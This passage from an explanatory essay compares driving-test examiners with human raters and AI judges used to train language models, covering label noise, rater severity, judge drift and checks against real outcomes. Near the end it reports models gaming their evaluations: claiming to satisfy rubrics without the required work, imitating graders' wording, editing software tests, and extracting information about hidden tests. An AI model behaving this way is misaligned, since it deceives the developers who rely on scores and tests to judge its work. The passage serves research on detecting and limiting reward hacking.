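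More samples don't correct the graders' errors, however, and a model in training has far more chances to learn from those errors than a learner driver has to learn from an examiner's. A British learner takes the test a few times and hears about their faults afterwards. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* had about 15,000 responses graded in one small experiment, and each grade could influence its later answers.

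Learners benefit from errors in the test. As we saw, a learner with a 16% chance of passing each time would have a 58% chance of passing within five attempts. But passing by mistake doesn't make someone a worse driver, while training a model on its graders' mistakes may make it a worse model. Learners also have reasons to drive well that don't depend on the examiner, since they could be hurt in a crash. They learn mostly from instructors and practice, and the examiner mainly decides when they are good enough.

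Research on driving examiners may lead readers to underestimate the harm that rater error does in AI training. An examiner who doesn't notice missed blind spot checks passes some drivers who should have failed, whereas a rater who doesn't notice invented citations may teach a model to invent them, and every copy of the model will then do so. If developers use ratings only to evaluate a model and never to train or select it, the effects of rater error are much closer to those of examiner error.

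### Repeated ratings and severity

Having several people rate the same response reduces random errors, but for training it is usually better to use those ratings to label more pairs once each. By the calculation we used for close pairs, a label that is right 84% of the time is worth (2 × 0.84 − 1)², or 0.46, of a perfect label. A majority of three such labels on one pair is worth 0.74, while single labels on three different pairs are worth 1.38 in total.

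Developers who label every pair only once can't find out how often their raters are wrong. Luo and colleagues calculated that if the true gap between two responses is 1, and flipped and correct labels are equally likely, even someone who knew the true gap would wrongly guess whether a single label was flipped 27% of the time. A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and a random subset several times.

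Training methods can also compensate for some random errors. Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. In their language-model experiment, which flipped some labels at random, the method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Yet its win rate stayed between 53% and 55% as flips increased, better than that of ordinary training on unflipped labels. Another recent method, PLC-DPO, did equally well. Because all the flips were random, neither result covers errors that raters share. Luo and colleagues warn that when errors follow a pattern, ordinary training can produce a model that has learned the pattern. Their method starts from that model and may stay close to it.

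Modeling rater severity helps when different raters score different systems. Psychiatrist A's scores were on average 0.55 points higher than psychiatrist C's. If A had rated only GPT-5 and C only Claude, GPT-5 would have appeared about half a point better even if the two were equally good. Developers can avoid this by having every rater score every system, or they can adjust for severity as researchers do for examiners. But the adjustment would treat C's insistence on disclaimers as strictness, when it may be a standard the developer ought to adopt.

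### Reporting agreement and watching for drift

Developers should report how often raters agree with each other alongside any score that measures agreement with raters. Suppose a model matches a rater on 80% of questions, while two raters match each other on 73%. The model's score looks mediocre compared with 100% but superhuman compared with 73%. If errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, the model is right about 94% of the time. If the raters share mistakes, the model may have learned some of them. The 73% doesn't show which is true, but readers need it to interpret the 80%.

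In their study of rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues reported how well their three reference AI models agreed with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro F1, which is within the range for agreement between people on similar benchmarks. The researchers therefore treated the models as a better reference than the training judge, but not as ground truth.

During training, developers can compare the training judge's scores with those of a judge that the model has had no chance to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A fixed bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises, so if that happens, something else must be wrong. This check can still miss errors that both judges share.

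A more direct defence is to require the judge to cite evidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. Late in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between those answers. The researchers regraded answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

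Developers can also collect new ratings of the model's current outputs, since the old ratings may cover behavior it no longer shows. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

When developers know which bias raters share, they can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a model might learn to exploit that detector. They also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake it contains. If they are right, developers could reduce the bias simply by having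 someone else rate the answers.

### Checking against outcomes

None of these methods can reliably expose an error that every available judge shares. To find one, developers need evidence that doesn't come from judges, such as the crash record of Waymo's cars.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a small example from Wahi's 2026 work. After an automatic change to a model's instructions, its score for matching the expected explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to imitate the wording of those explanations, but it was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

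Outcomes are harder to measure for a chatbot that gives medical or emotional advice, because the developer rarely learns what the user did next and good advice can be followed by a bad result. Developers could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of the chatbot and track what happens to them, but studying rare harms such as suicide would require enormous samples, for the same reason that crashes are hard to study in new drivers.

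Models can also exploit outcome measures once those measures affect their reward. Redwood's models, for example, learned to edit the software tests that checked whether their code worked. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Developers therefore need to keep some outcome checks out of training and model selection, and to replace them when a model may have learned what they contain.
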